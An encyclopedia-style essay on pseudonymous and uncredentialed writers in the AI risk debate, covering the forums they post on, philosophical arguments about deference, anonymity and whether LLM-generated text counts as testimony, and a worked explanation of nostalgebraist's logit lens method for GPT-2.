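# Pseudonymous and uncredentialed writers in the AI risk debate, and how their claims are judged

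## Who writes under a pseudonym about AI risk, and where

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will do harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. AI safety is the research field that tries to prevent this, and much of its work concerns alignment. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, call an AI system aligned when it behaves according to the values of a particular party, such as one person, an organisation or all of humanity. Much of the early writing on these subjects appeared on web forums and personal sites without peer review. Many of the writers had no degree or post in the field, and some of them used pseudonyms.

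### Hidden names and missing credentials

Hiding one's name is different from lacking credentials, though people often confuse the two. A credential is a mark of competence from an institution, such as a degree, a post or a peer-reviewed publication. A writer with no credential in the relevant field is uncredentialed, whether or not they use their real name. The AI risk debate includes both named and pseudonymous writers, with and without credentials.

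David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, writes under his own name and posts on the same forum as the amateurs. Eliezer Yudkowsky also writes under his own name but has no degree. In 2000 he founded the institute now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces the modern field of alignment to his work. The writer titotal keeps a legal name private but claims to have trained as a computational physicist.

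Gwern Branwen, usually called Gwern, writes under a pseudonym and does not present credentials as a reason to trust him, though he mentions in passing that he graduated. On his site's *About Gwern* page, he calls himself a freelance writer and researcher and lists some past clients. He says the facts readers expect from such a page, including famous affiliations, are "almost entirely useless" for predicting anything about him, and gives the results of standardized personality tests instead.

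Pseudonymous and uncredentialed writers are not entirely separate groups to a reader, because a credential usually can't be checked without knowing whose it is. When titotal claims to be a physicist, readers have only titotal's word and whatever they can infer from the quality of the physics. *The Ethics of Posting*, a pseudonymous 2023 essay, discusses someone who dismisses an analysis by saying they are a professional statistician. That claim deserves more weight from a named statistician, or from a pseudonymous account with a visible track record in statistics, than from an unknown account, whose owner would first have to demonstrate the expertise.

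A writer may also have credentials in an unrelated field. The blogger Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist, so he has credentials on antidepressants but not on machine learning.

### Pseudonymous and anonymous

A pseudonym is a lasting name, other than the author's legal one, under which a writer builds a record of work. Anonymous writing appears under no lasting name, so its author builds no such record. In everyday speech, people use "anonymous" for both. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Gwern in August 2024, introduced him as an anonymous writer, though anyone who doubts one of Gwern's essays can read years of others under the same name.

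A better example of real anonymity is the 4chan user who solved an open problem in combinatorics during a discussion of anime. *The Ethics of Posting* describes how mathematicians accepted the proof and credited it to "Anonymous 4chan poster". The user gained no reputation that could make their next proof more believable. Burner accounts, which people open for a single purpose and then abandon, also count as anonymous here, because almost no track record builds up under their names.

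The writer titotal has built a reputation under a lasting pseudonym without readers needing to know who titotal is. On LessWrong, the largest of the forums, titotal's page shows 2,089 points of karma, the score from readers' votes, and lists a June 2025 critique that alone had 376 points. On another forum, a regular who posts as JWS chose titotal's replication of some disputed cost-effectiveness calculations as the best post of 2024.

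A pseudonym's reputation can also fall. *The Ethics of Posting* names a pseudonymous critic whom other members had caught running sockpuppets, extra accounts that one person uses to fake the support of several. The name was still associated with the sockpuppets when the essay appeared. However, the damage does not spread to the author's job or friendships, as it would under a legal name, and a disgraced author can always drop the pseudonym and start again from nothing. Levin, a commenter on the same forum, conceded that durable pseudonyms may give less accountability than a "wallet name" but thought they were enough for good discussion in practice.

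### The venues

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main authors. According to a history on the EA Forum, Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009 and used his old posts as its first content. The site's stated subject is human rationality, but many alignment researchers now use it as their meeting place.

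The Alignment Forum is a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, whose team launched it in October 2018 after two months of open testing. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) presented it as a hub for technical research that would also make it easier for new people to start. But membership is hard to get. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, only 50 to 100 members could post there without review in 2021. Working in the field professionally does not earn someone membership, and the recommended route is to write a lot of good material on LessWrong until several existing members are excited by it. Membership is therefore something like a credential granted by the forum itself, and a person without a degree can earn it.

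The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum serves a movement that tries to work out how money and effort can do the most good, so its posts cover global health and animal welfare as well as AI. Its *Guide to norms on the Forum* permits pseudonymous accounts, encourages real names without requiring them, and prohibits revealing the name of anyone who prefers to keep it private. Contributors need not be "an expert or accredited in any way", but they should make clear how confident they are, and the guide recommends the confidence tags on Gwern's essays as an example.

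Writers also publish on X, formerly Twitter, and on personal sites and newsletters, where they answer to no moderator. Much of the writing appears in more than one of these places, and several of the best-known LessWrong posts are copies of personal blog posts. Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that by the time a big machine-learning paper reaches a conference, people have usually seen it on Twitter.

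Discussion of AI risk developed in these places mainly because it had few others. Until quite recently most academics regarded worries about existential risk from AI as "very fringe", in Krueger's words. The main exception was the institute that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. The early money came from private backers, and the *Timeline of AI safety* lists Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn among them.

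Neglect is only part of the explanation. By 2018 the people who built the Alignment Forum could have founded a journal, and they said they might have done so two decades earlier. They chose an online forum because they thought it now offered faster and more comprehensive peer review, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* page. Votes and comments may not count as peer review, and some in the field evidently want the traditional kind as well. *An Alignment Journal* announces a dedicated publication with an editorial board of established alignment researchers.

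### The writers

Six names recur in what follows.

- Gwern writes long essays on his own site, Gwern.net, and says he is best known for his work on AI scaling, the idea that AI systems improve mainly by getting bigger.
- Scott Alexander was an early regular on LessWrong and left around 2013 to start a blog, which became one of the most widely read in this circle. He has since made his full name public.
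- The writer nostalgebraist posts on Tumblr and LessWrong about how language models work, including a 2020 post on the "logit lens", a way of looking inside them.
- The writer janus, active on LessWrong and X, studies the characters that language models take on.
- titotal is a sceptic about AI catastrophe who checks other people's calculations, on both forums and in a newsletter.
- 1a3orn, on LessWrong and a personal site, goes back to the sources behind claims about AI policy.

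Pseudonymous writers on AI risk hold different views. Gwern plans on the assumption that human-level AI will arrive within a few years, while titotal thinks the case for extinction risk has far less evidence than such a claim needs.

### Why write under a pseudonym

Gwern Branwen gives the fullest account of why he writes under a pseudonym in the *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*. Asked for the most underrated benefit of anonymity, he said that people project less onto a writer they can't assign to a camp in advance, so they have to "read you a little bit to even begin to dismiss you". He called the chance to "get a hearing at all" the biggest benefit. Safety matters to him too, though less. He is glad that strangers can't mail heroin to his home or "swat" him, which means making a false emergency call that sends armed police to someone's door.

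A pseudonym appeals to writers without credentials because it keeps readers from looking them up. Many readers who searched for a legal name and found no university or publications would stop there. Pseudonyms seem to work best for newcomers, though, because readers form preconceptions about an established pseudonym too. Gwern complains in the same interview that quite a few readers now treat him either as a guru, whose site they accept "as gospel", or as a "trickster devil". He had hoped a pseudonym would lead people to read him differently.

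Gwern has another reason to prefer a lasting pseudonym to anonymity. In *You Should Write More Online*, he argues that text written under "stable nyms" enters the training data of large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn to predict text, and so influences the knowledge and values of future models. He reports that janus has traced a mentor-like "Gwern" character in current models' output to his early writing about LLMs. He also says that LLMs can identify comments he left unsigned, which is a risk for anyone who chose a pseudonym for protection.

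Other writers give more ordinary motives. The EA Forum's guide acknowledges that people find it easier to voice an unpopular opinion anonymously, and many owners of burner accounts say they fear professional retaliation. Levin doubted that this fear is the real reason as often as people claim, because if a community sympathises with people who fear for their careers and looks down on those who only fear embarrassment, both groups will say they fear for their careers. Levin accepted that effective altruist institutions retaliate about as much as other white-collar employers, but attributed the known cases to more serious matters than forum posts.

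A pseudonym may offer little protection anyway. *Consider Changing Your Forum Username to Your Real Name*, a post addressed to EA Forum members, says that most of the frequent posters there are fairly easy to identify.

### The objection from accountability

The usual complaint about pseudonyms is that they let people escape the consequences of what they write. This complaint peaked on the EA Forum in early 2023, when a series of burner accounts made accusations against people and organisations in the movement. *The number of burner accounts is too damn high* treated the accounts as a sign that members did not trust each other. *The Ethics of Posting* argued more systematically that someone who reports misconduct under a legal name gives others a way to check the story and risks their reputation if it proves false. A pseudonymous accuser, it added, often has to leave out the details that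 would make checking possible, because they would reveal who the accuser is.

Jeff Kaufman, a blogger in the same community, discussed a hard case in *Pseudonymity and Accusations* (2023). Avery, writing as "Alex", publicly accuses Pat of abuse, and Pat replies that Alex was the abusive one. Some readers believe Pat and want to be careful around Alex, but they do not know who Alex is, and the forums punish anyone who tells them. (LessWrong had recently banned a commenter for a week for trying to reveal a name.) A firm rule against unmasking gives a large advantage to whoever accuses first, but dropping the rule would expose real victims. Kaufman, who favours letting people write under pseudonyms, called the matter messy and could suggest only that someone trusted and not close to the dispute should decide.

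These are strong points about accusations, but they apply less to most of what Gwern, titotal and the others publish about AI, which consists of arguments, calculations and readings of papers that anyone with the time and skill can check. A reader can find a mistake in a formula without knowing who made it. But most readers lack the time or the skill, and would ordinarily rely on a degree or a journal's name to decide what is worth checking.

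When Patel asked about the pitfalls of working in isolation, Gwern said that a person writing alone "could be arbitrarily wrong" with no colleague to say so, and that he had watched independent writers grow resentful and become cranks. This danger comes more from working outside an institution than from using a pseudonym, so Yudkowsky, who writes under his own name, is as exposed to it as Gwern.

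Universities use examinations, hiring and peer review to screen out cranks, though imperfectly, while the forums rely on their readers. The forums' founders considered this a better kind of review, but Krueger has warned LessWrong's members that some established researchers see them as confident beginners who do not know how little they know. Both opinions depend on whether readers can tell good work from bad without signs of institutional approval.

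## Theory: when does it matter who is speaking?

One answer is that a reader who understands an argument has little reason to care who made it. The best-known statement of this view is Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). More than a hundred later posts and comments on LessWrong and the EA Forum link to it. The essay's conclusion follows from its premises, so people mostly dispute how often those premises hold.

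### Argument and authority

Yudkowsky starts with two pairs of speakers. Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent, each make a surprising claim about rocks and give no reasons. A listener, Arthur, thinks Barry's claim is 90% likely to be true and Charles's 10%. David and Ernie each make a surprising claim about physics. David gives a detailed argument with references, Ernie gives a poor one, and Arthur again settles on 90% and 10%. Arthur then learns that Barry and Charles have equally good technical arguments, and that David and Ernie have roughly the same credentials. Barry's claim now has at best a small advantage over Charles's, while David's keeps a large one over Ernie's.

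Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry with an idea from probability theory. One piece of evidence screens off another when someone who has the first learns nothing more from the second. Suppose a sprinkler is on for 10% of the night, and the sidewalk is slippery for 90% of the time the sprinkler is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should give a 9% chance that the sidewalk is slippery. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, even after learning that it is night, because the time is relevant only as evidence of whether the sprinkler is on.

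Experts are a clue to arguments in the same way, if four things hold:

1. True claims tend to have better arguments in their favour than false ones.
2. Experts notice how good the arguments are and form their beliefs accordingly.
3. The truth affects what experts believe only through those arguments.
4. The reader knows the whole argument and can tell how good it is.

It then follows that P(true | argument, expert) = P(true | argument). Once the reader has the argument, the expert's opinion changes nothing.

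An example shows what happens when the fourth premise fails. A claim is as likely to be true as false. It has a good argument with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. A reader judges correctly whether an argument is good 70% of the time, an expert does so 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The reader approves of an argument after either recognizing a good one or mistaking a bad one for good. If the claim is true, the probability of approval is therefore (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.62. If the claim is false, it is (0.2 × 0.7) + (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.38. Because the claim started with even odds, it is 62% likely to be true given the reader's approval. The other cases are calculated the same way.

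| Evidence | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| The reader approves | 0.62 |
| The expert approves | 0.74 |
| Both approve | 0.77 |
| The reader approves, the expert does not | 0.32 |
| A reader who never errs approves | 0.80 |

A reader who finds the argument good gains a lot from hearing that the expert does too, while someone who already knows the expert's opinion gains only 0.03 by reading the argument. If the reader finds the argument good and the expert does not, the claim is probably false. Only a reader who never errs can ignore the expert, because the expert's opinion adds nothing once the argument's real quality is known. An ordinary reader has only an impression of that quality, so the expert's opinion is still useful.

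If the third premise fails, even the perfect reader needs the expert's judgment. Suppose the expert has judged a second, unpublished argument of the same kind. The expert's approval of it then raises the perfect reader's confidence from 0.80 to 0.92, and disapproval lowers it to 0.58. Yudkowsky concedes that good authorities are more likely to know of counterevidence, and that judging a step in an argument may take intuitions that come from thirty years of experience. He therefore thinks that if he and the physicist E. T. Jaynes made the same statement about Bayesian probability, Jaynes would deserve more belief, but only slightly. He mentions that he found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books, "because algebra trumps authority". However, a competent reader comes closer to never erring in algebra than in other subjects.

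Arguments about AI leave more room for missing counterevidence. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that very high confidence in a "fast take-off", in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming abilities very quickly, was unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s because its supporters had not yet addressed many possible counterarguments. When other writers later published arguments for a slow take-off, a number of people moved towards that view. A reader in 2005 could have followed every step of the published case for a fast take-off without noticing that these counterarguments were missing.

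The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay that authors rarely give full technical arguments to readers who can follow them, and often publish only a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people generally trust authority too much when they can partly judge the arguments themselves. Seventeen years later, another commenter thought much of the public now made the opposite mistake, because popular cranks have audiences who wrongly believe they can follow the technical details. In the example above, a reader judging alone who is right 70% of the time but thinks the figure is 95% will put the claim at 0.77 instead of 0.62, which is as confident as they should be if the expert agreed.

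The expert's 90% is also an assumption. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that expert judgements made under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance. If the expert in the example is no better than the reader, approval from both makes the claim 71% likely, and if the expert does no better than a coin toss, the expert's approval adds nothing. Forecasts about advanced AI are judgements under uncertainty, so a credential in computer science may deserve much less weight there than in a dispute about how an existing system works.

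### What a novice can find out

Readers who can't check an argument need some other way to choose between authors. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can have good reason to trust one expert over a rival without first becoming an expert. Some philosophers think people may believe what others tell them by default, but this doesn't help when two speakers contradict each other. Facts about the speaker can also override the default. For example, a driver resting in a parked car with closed eyes may reasonably believe a stranger's description of the passing traffic, until the driver looks up and sees that the stranger is blindfolded.

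Goldman lists five sources of evidence for judging experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them, their interests and biases, and their track records. A lasting pseudonym still lets readers check a writer's arguments and track record, but it hides credentials and most interests, and makes agreement harder to interpret.

Novices who can't judge an argument's premises can still learn from how the experts handle each other's objections. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification and considers it delicate, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. A novice may also fail to notice that a fluent reply doesn't address the objection. Still, forums suit this kind of evidence fairly well, because a pseudonymous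 author can answer critics in writing over several days and anyone can read the exchange afterwards.

Counting the experts on each side works only if they form their views somewhat independently. A guru's followers who believe whatever the guru believes add nothing to the guru's word, however many they are. Goldman makes the condition exact. If expert X believes a claim H, a second expert Y adds evidence by agreeing only when

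P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

Y's agreement with X adds evidence only if Y is less likely to agree when X is wrong. If Y follows X only 40% of the time, but at the same rate whether X is right or wrong, Y's agreement adds nothing. In the earlier example, if three independent readers with 70% accuracy all approve of an argument, the claim is 76% likely, slightly more than with the lone expert. If two of them merely copied the first, the figure stays at 62%. This matters for karma because later voters can see what earlier voters thought. Pseudonyms make independence harder to judge, because two accounts may belong to colleagues who share an office, or to one person.

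Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement, because examiners give degrees to people who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts that the examiners consider basic. Readers usually can't use a pseudonymous writer's degree as evidence, but experts can still appraise the writer's work. A named researcher can recommend a pseudonymous post, and the Alignment Forum admits new members based on their writing. Credentials are weaker evidence in disputes about a field's foundations, because the examiners have already taken a side.

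A pseudonymous writer's interests are the hardest thing for readers to learn. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. Someone reading a pseudonymous post on AI regulation can't tell whether its author works for an AI company or hopes for a grant from a group that wants stricter rules. The author can declare an interest or deny having one, but readers can't verify either statement. Goldman worries more about biases that affect a whole field, such as a habit of overstating results to attract funding, because novices can hardly detect them. In such a field, an outsider who doesn't depend on its money may be more reliable than a credentialed insider, but readers can confirm that independence only if they know who the outsider is.

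Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Ordinary people in 2001 could not have said whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Novices can therefore check an expert's old predictions without learning the field. If the predictions were right, they can also extend their trust to people that expert has trained or recommended. Forum readers can often check a writer's record by searching years of posts under a single pseudonym, which jurors have no chance to do with an expert witness's past.

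Pseudonyms allow one kind of cheating. Someone could open sixteen accounts, give each a different set of answers to four yes-or-no questions, and keep only the account that got all four right. This is much harder when each question has many possible answers, and Goldman relies on that when he argues that experts' successes are not luck. Only actual forecasts can show how well track records predict future accuracy.

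### The case for deferring

Gregory Lewis (2017), then working on catastrophic biological risks, argues in *In defence of epistemic modesty* that people should rely on experts far more than they do. He addressed the essay particularly to the effective altruist and rationalist communities. Deference means adopting a belief because someone else holds it, without checking the reasons. Lewis recommends a strong form of it, in which people give their own opinion no more weight than that of any other equally capable person, and on most subjects give experts more weight than either.

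Lewis's main argument is about symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have shared all their evidence, but Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice only 40%. An outsider who knows this but knows nothing about trees should say 60%. If the same disagreement arose over ten thousand trees, the outsider would make smaller errors by splitting the difference than by siding with either. Adam knows everything the outsider knows, so Lewis thinks Adam should say 60% too. Adam's reasons for saying oak are already part of his 80%, so if he moves back towards that figure he counts them twice. If Beatrice were an expert and Adam were not, he should move almost all the way to her figure, as someone with a sundial would accept the time from an atomic clock.

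Lewis warns against arguments that seem to refute a whole profession. A student may learn in an introductory course that a minimum wage must put poor workers out of work, and then find that economists disagree about it. The economists know the introductory argument, so their disagreement probably rests on things the student hasn't learned. A critic has to answer Lewis's question, "How are you better?" Showing that experts are biased isn't enough, because amateurs may have the same bias and less knowledge.

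Scott Alexander came to a similar view from his own experience with bad arguments. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first published in 2013, he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit his theories about the planets. Velikovsky's book seemed obviously right to him, then the rebuttals did, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth only after reading other cranks, who were almost as persuasive and contradicted each other. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

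Alexander defends this in Bayesian terms. If false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, his being convinced by an argument is not evidence for it. He is then like the reader in the earlier example who judges arguments correctly 50% of the time, and whose approval leaves the claim's probability at 0.50. He limits the advice to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reason in most other cases. He also values people who don't defer, because only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

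Deferring requires knowing whom to defer to, and Lewis discusses several cases where this is hard. In one, philosophers of religion study the arguments for God's existence more closely than anyone, and most of them believe in God, although most philosophers do not. People who already believe are presumably more likely to enter the field. Lewis therefore gives their majority view less weight and puts the probability of theism at 0.1. He admits that such corrections bring back the personal judgement that modesty was meant to replace.

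AI safety has the same problem. People who spend years studying whether AI could cause human extinction were probably worried about it before they began, so counting how many of them agree overstates the strength of the evidence. Researchers who build AI systems chose their field for other reasons, but they have careers to protect and may never have studied the arguments about risk. Lewis gives a historical parallel in which it was not obvious beforehand that physics was the relevant subject. In the early 1940s, someone who asked explosives experts whether vastly more powerful bombs were possible would probably have heard no, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes.

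A new field may have no established experts. Lewis thought this was nearly true of his own work on biological risks. He recommends asking experts in neighbouring fields, or imagining what a large group of reasonable people would conclude if they studied the question. Where capable people remain hopelessly divided, he doubts that one more person will do better by reasoning alone. This is a reason to be uncertain about AI risk, but not to dismiss the danger because experts disagree.

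Widespread deference also makes the consensus that people defer to less reliable. Suppose Adam is at 0.8, Beatrice moves from 0.4 to 0.6 out of respect for him, and a third person, Charlie, independently arrives at 0.4. The average of their reported opinions is 0.6, but the average of their independent judgements is 0.53. A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of *In defence of epistemic modesty* described unpublished simulations of people who guess a cow's weight one after another. The more each person deferred to the average of earlier guesses, the more slowly the crowd approached the right answer.

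Lewis proposes that people keep two probabilities, one "by my lights" and one that accounts for everyone else's opinion, and that they usually publish the first and act on the second. On this view, a pseudonymous writer who argues for an unpopular position is useful even if the position is probably wrong, because the field needs independent judgements. Readers can welcome the argument without adopting its conclusion. But people may not be able to spend years defending a view they think is probably false, and Lewis himself suspects that groundbreaking researchers may need to be overconfident.

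### Anonymity and accountability

Calculations about experts leave out whether a writer has a reason to be honest, which matters more when the writer reports facts that nobody else can check. In *Anonymous Assertions*, the philosopher Sanford Goldberg (2013) argues that hiding who is speaking weakens a claim, even if the speaker and the claim stay the same. He starts by assuming that people should assert something only if they have adequate grounds for it. Everyone who speaks a language knows this, so hearers feel entitled to ask how a speaker knows, and speakers expect the question. Speakers who assert things carelessly can lose trust, friends or a job.

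Anonymous speakers escape most of these consequences, and speaker and audience each know that the other knows this. Goldberg concludes that two equally well-informed people could hear the same claim from the same speaker, one face to face and the other anonymously, and only the first would be justified in believing it. The Rhodes University thesis *Anonymous testimony and epistemic responsibility* likewise places responsibility on the hearer when the speaker is anonymous.

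Goldberg allows exceptions. An expert hearer may recognise that only someone who knew the subject could have made the claim. A trusted group can check anonymous statements and take responsibility for those it passes on, an arrangement Goldberg calls a security wall. A site can also let anyone correct anything, as Wikipedia does. LessWrong and the EA Forum partly resemble Wikipedia in this respect, since any member can post a correction below a mistaken claim, but only the author or a moderator can change the post.

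Goldberg's argument applies only partly to writers such as Gwern and titotal. He counts people who post under pseudonyms as anonymous, but he also says that ordinary assertion works because the speaker's identity "can be known and tracked over time". Readers can track a lasting pseudonym without knowing whose it is. In *Sincerely, Anonymous*, Grace Paterson (2020) describes pseudonymous speech as partly anonymous because an audience can connect everything a speaker does under the name, but nothing the speaker does outside it. Pseudonymous writers therefore keep some of the incentive to be careful that Goldberg thinks anonymity removes.

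Paterson also distinguishes between open and hidden pseudonyms. Edward Gorey signed some of his books "Ogdred Weary", an anagram that readers could recognise as a joke, whereas Mary Ann Evans chose "George Eliot" because it would pass for a real man's name. Readers can be more sceptical when they can see that a name is a pseudonym, as they can with titotal and 1a3orn.

Karen Frost-Arnold argues in *Trustworthiness and Truth* (2014) that requiring legal names on forums could leave people knowing less. She judges a community by whether its members end up with true beliefs, and distinguishes gaining truths from avoiding errors. A strict filter may block many falsehoods but also so many truths that people are left with no opinion on important questions. She argues that holding people accountable for their posts under their legal identities can make a community less diverse, which harms both its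 supply of truths and its ability to catch mistakes. For example, an employee who has seen a safety failure at an AI company may say nothing if they can only speak under their legal name.

Frost-Arnold takes the dangers of anonymity seriously. In 2011 a blog called *A Gay Girl in Damascus* attracted Western reporters with its account of the Syrian uprising. When a post announced that its author had been kidnapped, thousands joined a campaign to free her. An American man in Edinburgh had invented her and written every post. The blog had appeared under one name for four months, but this continuous record did not protect its readers. Nearly everything in it was presented as personal experience, which they could not check. Arguments and calculations about AI are safer because readers can check them, but an unnamed insider's account of events at a laboratory carries the same risk as the blog.

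Her figures on Wikipedia show the trade-off more clearly. In one study, vandalism made up 4% of edits, and anonymous users were responsible for 97% of it. Another study found that unregistered users had contributed about 31% of page versions. Together, the figures imply that roughly one anonymous edit in eight was vandalism, although the two studies did not measure quite the same thing. A ban on anonymous editing would have prevented nearly all of the vandalism, but it would also have lost a large number of ordinary contributions.

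Frost-Arnold does not claim that accountability is always harmful, and asks for more evidence about particular communities. She also says little about punishments that affect only an online persona, such as a loss of esteem, beyond noting that they share many of the same problems. Forums that permit lasting pseudonyms rely on these punishments, so her argument counts against legal-name rules more clearly than it supports any particular alternative.

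### Text from a language model

Everything so far assumes that a person vouches for the text, even if readers don't know who it is. This may not be true when someone posts LLM-generated text. TsviBT's *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on LessWrong, argues against presenting such text as if a person wrote it. Testimony here means a statement that someone asserts on their own word and can be held accountable for.

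TsviBT argues that an author's thinking matters to readers even if someone who thinks differently would have published an identical text. A possible objection is that the difference can't affect readers, because they see the same words either way. TsviBT answers that text does not screen off thought, since readers use it to learn what its author has seen, how the author reasons, and how far to trust the author next time. The same sentence about a laboratory accident is worth much more from a witness than from someone who made it up.

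The rest of the argument resembles Goldberg's. Readers can't verify most of what they read, so they depend on authors who risk their reputation and will answer questions. They also need to trace claims to their origin. If Carol calls Alice a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but both are relying on Eve, then Eve is the only independent source. LLM text tends to restate a vague consensus without naming anyone, and readers can easily mistake it for an independent opinion. This is Goldman's problem of followers who copy a guru, except that there is no guru anyone could find and question.

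TsviBT also argues against posting such text. If it contains surprising claims that the person posting it hasn't investigated, they don't know enough to publish them. If they have investigated the claims, they could write something better themselves. If nothing in the text is surprising, there is little reason to post it. The weakest step is the assumption that someone who has investigated the claims could write something better, because a careful researcher may write badly or work in a foreign language. TsviBT would still prefer that person's clumsy draft, since its mistakes and odd phrasing reveal how the author thinks, but concedes that the objection weakens as a person rewrites more of the text.

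Part of the essay depends on what LLMs could do in 2025. It describes them as unable to correct themselves or run experiments, which AI agents now do. The argument about reputation doesn't rely on those limits. TsviBT writes that even if LLMs are genuine minds, their text is not the testimony of the person who posts it. LessWrong has since based rules on this idea.

Philosophers mostly agree that machines don't testify. Ori Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three reasons in the literature: machines have no intentions, nobody can hold them responsible, and people can rely on them but not trust them in the sense that allows for betrayal. Yet people do learn from machines. A traveller who discovers that a station announcement is automated still has good reason to believe the train times. Freiman proposes the term "AI-testimony"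 for statements that a machine generates and delivers with no other person directly involved, and that strike people as similar to human speech. A chatbot's answer to its user would qualify, but the same answer pasted into a forum post apparently would not, because a person has delivered it and readers may not know a machine was involved.

One objection is that people can take responsibility for words they did not write. A minister who reads out a speechwriter's text is responsible for its content, and someone who posts LLM text could accept the same responsibility. TsviBT's best reply is that readers also want to question someone who knows why a claim is there, and a person who has only skimmed the output can't answer their questions.

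Machine-checked proofs are a stronger objection. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. In the earlier example, the checker corresponds to a reader who almost never errs. If the axioms are true, no false statement has a valid proof, so the chance of a good argument for a false claim also falls from 0.2 to zero. Once the checker accepts a proof, the theorem is almost certainly true, whether the author is a professor, a 4chan user or an LLM, and nobody has to vouch for the result.

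TsviBT's claim that LLM text "categorically" fails to do the work of human writing in communication is too strong. A large part of that work is establishing that something is true, and in mathematics LLM text can do this without an accountable author. TsviBT can accept that a checked proof is not testimony, since its readers don't rely on the author's word, but the claim about communication covers proofs too.

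Few claims about AI risk are open to this kind of checking. A program can confirm that a theorem about an idealised agent follows from its definitions, but someone still has to judge whether the definitions describe any real AI system and whether the English summary matches the formal statement. Claims about how quickly AI will improve or how companies will respond to a warning can't be proved as theorems. A reader can rerun a published forecasting model no matter who or what wrote it, but often still has to rely on somebody's judgement about whether its inputs are reasonable.

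## Ideas that passed from pseudonymous posts into research

Readers can check some claims about language models almost as easily as a formal proof, by running the author's code and looking at the result. The writer nostalgebraist published such a claim in 2020, using a method now known as the logit lens. Other influential ideas from pseudonymous writers came with no such test, so researchers needed other reasons to take them seriously. Two examples are Gwern's 2020 argument that AI systems would become generally intelligent mainly by getting larger, and janus's 2022 description of language models as simulators of characters.

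### The logit lens

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, processes text as tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next token. It represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A person can learn almost nothing by looking directly at the numbers in a middle layer.

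In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist proposed applying the final conversion early:

1. Give the model a text and take the vector h at one position after some middle layer.
2. Rescale the vector with the normalization that the model ordinarily applies after its last layer.
3. Multiply the result by the model's output matrix W_U, which has one row for each token.
4. Read off the tokens with the highest scores.

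As a formula, logits = W_U · norm(h).

Suppose a toy model with a three-word vocabulary is predicting the next word after "The capital of France is". Its output matrix has the rows (2, 1) for "Paris", (1, 2) for "Rome" and (−1, 0) for "cheese". After normalization, the vector at a middle layer is (0.6, 0.8). The score for "Paris" is (2 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.8) = 2.0, and the scores for "Rome" and "cheese" are 2.2 and −0.6. Raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total gives probabilities of 53% for Rome, 44% for Paris and 3% for cheese. If the vector at the last layer is (0.96, 0.28), the same calculation gives Paris 65% and Rome 33%. The lens therefore shows the model's top prediction changing from Rome at the middle layer to Paris at the last layer.

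nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 as it read the abstract of the paper that introduced its successor, GPT-3. The guesses in early layers were often nonsense. Later layers produced words of roughly the right kind, and the guesses then settled towards the model's final answer, often well before the last layer. After "model with 175", a middle layer guessed "million". The final answer was a comma, though the abstract continues with "billion". In another test, the text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", and GPT-2 had to supply the second "plasma". It got the word right, but the lens showed no sign of it until the last few layers.

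The post included a notebook of code, so readers could repeat the analysis on their own texts. In the post, nostalgebraist had compared each layer's guesses with the final output and concluded that the model discarded its input almost at once. A commenter, Gurkenglas, pointed out that the measure of difference in those plots doesn't behave like a distance, so the plots could mislead. At the suggestion of Gurkenglas and another commenter, nostalgebraist added plots that compared each layer with the input, and the jump after the first layer was far smaller than it had first appeared.

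The post also explained how the method could fail. A model could do the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer. No information would be lost, but the output matrix would turn the vectors from the middle layers into gibberish. By 2021 nostalgebraist had found that the lens worked badly on GPT-Neo, another family of language models, and that a version that kept the model's last layer helped only partly.

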